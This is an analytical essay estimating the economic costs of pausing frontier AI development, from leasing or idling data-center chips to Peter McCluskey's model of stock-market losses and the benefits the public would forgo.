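A developer that pauses alone and can sublet its campus to a competitor loses very little on the chips. Such a lease has at least one precedent, though not in a pause. Galileo Research (2026) lists Colossus 1, a data center that Elon Musk's xAI built for its own models, as now leased to Anthropic.

A developer that sublets its computing to rivals during a pause speeds up their research. Suppose that three developers have equal amounts of computing for research, and one pauses for two years and rents its share to the other two, giving each 50% more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing used, so each rival would move about 22% faster and make about five months of extra progress over the two years. The developer that paused would save more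 than $11 billion on each gigawatt compared with leaving its chips idle. But if it paused because it thought more capable models were dangerous, it would have helped to bring them sooner.

A lease that allowed only inference could still help a rival train models, because the rival could move its own customers onto the rented chips and use the ones it already had for training. Selling inference directly to customers gives competitors less help, but the developer may not have enough customers to use a campus's full capacity, and it may have to cut prices to find more.

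The larger cost for a developer that pauses alone is probably the business it loses while competitors release better models. Anthropic was taking in about $68 billion a year by late 2026. A company with that revenue would lose $6.8 billion a year if sales fell by 10%, far more than it would lose by subletting a campus. A developer with large computing commitments may not survive losing much revenue. Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't commit to $1 trillion a year of computing even if its revenue seemed likely to reach that level, because nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue came in at $800 billion instead (Fortune, 2026).

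This is why Amodei wants developers to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination would protect each company's position relative to its rivals, but it would make the loss on chips worse, since nobody would be left who wanted to rent them for training.

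#### An industry-wide training pause

The $7.3 billion loss depends heavily on the assumption that inference uses half of all computing at the start. If inference used only a fifth, as at Anthropic, rents would fall so far that the campus would keep about 4% of its earnings and lose $11.8 billion, almost as much as in a full shutdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now reports how the company divides its computing. Similar figures from other developers would narrow this estimate more than another study of how long chips last.

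In this case, most of what chip owners lose goes to the people who use inference. Suppose owners collected $100 in rent before the pause, half from training and half from inference, and the pause halves the price of computing, so that they now collect $50. Inference users save $25 on what they were already buying. They also buy twice as much computing as before, and on the assumed demand curve the extra computing is worth about $10 more to them than they pay for it. Owners lose $50 and users gain $35, so the net loss is $15. Across the hyperscalers' whole fleet, a two-year pause would cost owners about $240 billion, but the net loss would be nearer $75 billion, not counting the value of the models that would have been trained.

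The wording of the rule could change the cost as well. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could stop training quickly by requiring companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. The rule is simple to enforce, but it would stop developers from using spare chips for safety research. That research earns no rent, but it is one of the main reasons for a pause.

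Rules that limited capabilities research without stopping it would shift less computing to other work. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing without limits and 20% with them. The company would need to find other work for 46% of its chips, compared with 66% if that research stopped entirely.

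Countries that didn't trust each other might need a harsher rule. The AI Futures Project thinks that if they agreed to pause without having prepared ways to check on one another, each might have to switch off most of its GPUs for a time. It suggests modifying data centers in advance so that they could run only inference. Over two years, running inference instead of standing idle would be worth about $5 billion for the example campus and about $160 billion for the hyperscalers' fleet. Governments could therefore justify spending a lot on verification if they thought a pause at all likely.

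#### A freeze on new capacity

If inference keeps growing, a four-year freeze costs the owner of existing chips less than a two-year freeze, because by the third year the chips earn more than they would have without a pause. The estimated cost of the two-year freeze is probably too high, since old chips would still be scarce for a while after it ended.

Owners of unfinished sites would do worse. Suppose the freeze begins when a company has just completed its $13 billion of buildings and power but has not received any chips. If it can cancel the chips, two idle years cost it $2.0 billion at 7% interest or $2.5 billion at 10%, plus any profit it expected beyond that interest. If the chips arrive anyway and it can't install them, they lose up to another $11.2 billion in value while in storage, before interest.

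Construction would take time to restart after a freeze. Epoch AI estimates that it takes one to two years to build a data center costing about $3 billion, about two years to complete a major upgrade to a chip factory, and four to five years to build a new leading-edge factory. A two-year freeze could therefore hold back new capacity for three or four years, and for longer if chip makers had canceled new factories. Allowing companies to keep their permits and finish their designs during the freeze would shorten the delay.

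A freeze is also the kind of pause most likely to slow the wider economy, because it stops construction. Furman estimates that the building boom and the accompanying stock-market gains have lowered American unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, and that this effect would reverse quickly if both disappeared. But the boom has also raised interest rates and held back housing investment, some of which would recover. Capital Economics, according to EconoTimes, expects a pullback to affect countries that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, more than the United States. Local opposition may cause part of a freeze without any decision about AI safety. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reported economists' warnings that a political backlash could stop much of the investment.

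#### A full shutdown

In a full shutdown, the chips earn nothing. On straight-line values, the owner would lose $12.2 billion over two years, which is close to an upper limit because stored chips would age slowly. If the shutdown is permanent, the owner loses $34.9 billion less whatever it can recover. Selling the buildings and power connection for half their remaining value would bring in $6.2 billion, and the chips would probably add little.

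### A forecast of what shareholders would lose

Peter McCluskey's model, published on Bayesian Investor and the discussion forum LessWrong, gives much larger losses. In his median case, the S&P 500 falls by 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
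| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Leading AI developers | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Companies that build on AI | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| The rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |

In McCluskey's scenario, the immediate losses from a two-year pause total $20 trillion. McCluskey assumes that by the end of 2027 governments see AI as somewhat more dangerous than nuclear arms. During the pause, spending on training falls by 90% and AI improves at a fifth of its unregulated speed. Regulation continues after the pause, and progress runs at half the unregulated rate.

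He also makes bold assumptions about what investors would have expected without a pause. In that case, investors in 2028 expect economic growth to rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040, and annual AI revenue to reach about $200 trillion. With a pause, AI revenue reaches $26 trillion. Interest rates in 2029 are 7% with a pause and 11% without one, and the lower rate limits the fall in share prices. He assumes that shares were not in a bubble before the pause, and that investors briefly overreact to it.

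McCluskey calls some of the assumptions arbitrary and tests how much they matter.

| Assumption he varied | Range tested | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Growth in computing without limits | 40% to 80% a year | 24.1% to 30.8% |
| Progress allowed after the pause | 75% to 30% of the unregulated rate | 24.5% to 30.3% |
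| Length of the pause | One to four years | 27.5% to 29.6% |
| How many tasks AI is about to master | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% |

When he varied the first two together, the fall ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%. He assumed the same general story about growth in all these tests, so the true uncertainty is much wider. The model's output also includes an "implied" loss for AI companies of about $840 trillion. This is more than 11 times his estimate of the S&P 500's total value, so it can't be a forecast of shareholders' losses.

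The example campus loses $6.1 billion if idle for one year and $24.5 billion if idle for four, but the length of the pause hardly matters in his model. Nearly all of the loss he estimates comes from slower growth after the pause, under the regulation he expects to follow. His yearly figures show about $540 trillion of lost AI revenue by 2040, before discounting, and only $1.8 trillion of it falls in the two years of the pause. His results are better read as the cost of a permanently slower AI industry than as the cost of stopping for two years.

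They are also losses of expected profit, most of which would come from chips that nobody has bought yet. If the hyperscalers' spending doubled again in 2027, the fleet calculation would put the unrecovered cost of their chips at about $1.5 trillion at the end of that year. Their shares lose $7.5 trillion in his model, so even a pause that made every chip worthless would explain only a fifth of the fall. Shareholders would still be poorer, but the rest of their loss would not be money spent on stranded equipment.

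A loss on this scale would still affect the rest of the economy. Econbrowser cites a figure of 2.7 cents less spending a year for each dollar of wealth lost. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by about $540 billion a year if American households bore all of it. That is roughly 2.5% of what Americans spend, or about a year's growth in consumption.

One LessWrong reader thought that McCluskey had confused the stock market with the economy. On this view, when investors leave AI companies, their money goes to the next-best use, and workers and capital follow over a longer period, so the lasting cost of a pause is the productivity that better AI would have brought. Another reader argued that the model leaves out politics, because AI companies can justify their valuations only by replacing human workers on a huge scale, and voters might not allow it. If so, the profits in the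 no-pause case were never likely, and a pause would destroy less value than the model estimates.

Another objection was to the two-year limit. McCluskey expects any pause to be a messy compromise among several goals, including protecting jobs. The reader who wanted to see the economics of a halt lasting decades replied that, after a pause that short and messy, humanity would be gone well before 2040. The reply points to a gap in the model, which gives no value to a lower risk of catastrophe. An investor who thought unregulated AI had a large chance of killing everyone should not count $200 trillion of revenue in 2040 as a loss from a pause.

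### What the public would go without

There are few estimates of the benefits a pause would forgo, but present evidence suggests those benefits are modest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effects on overall productivity appear small so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Firms could keep adopting existing models during a training pause, and cheaper computing might help them do so.

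The gains from future models could be far larger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates what customers would lose in a scenario where, once AI can fully automate software engineering, a developer devotes all of its computing to safety research before resuming development. In the cheapest version that meets the paper's safety limit, the research stage lasts seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. A stricter version, designed in case safety research works less well, costs them 13% of that value.

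The percentages look small because Li Gan's paper assumes that computing doubles every six months, so most of the five-year value comes in the last years. Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value in the cheapest version and all of it in the strict one. These plans also take chips away from customers, while an ordinary training pause would give them more. Gan presents the numbers as the result of judgments about AI's future, not as estimates.

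Even a fairly small benefit lost to a pause could outweigh the loss on chips. One percent of American output is more than $300 billion a year, so if a two-year pause delayed models that would have raised output by 1%, the lost output would be over $600 billion. In the training-pause example, the owners of the hyperscalers' chips lose about $240 billion. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a delay would also mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. He also believes that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.
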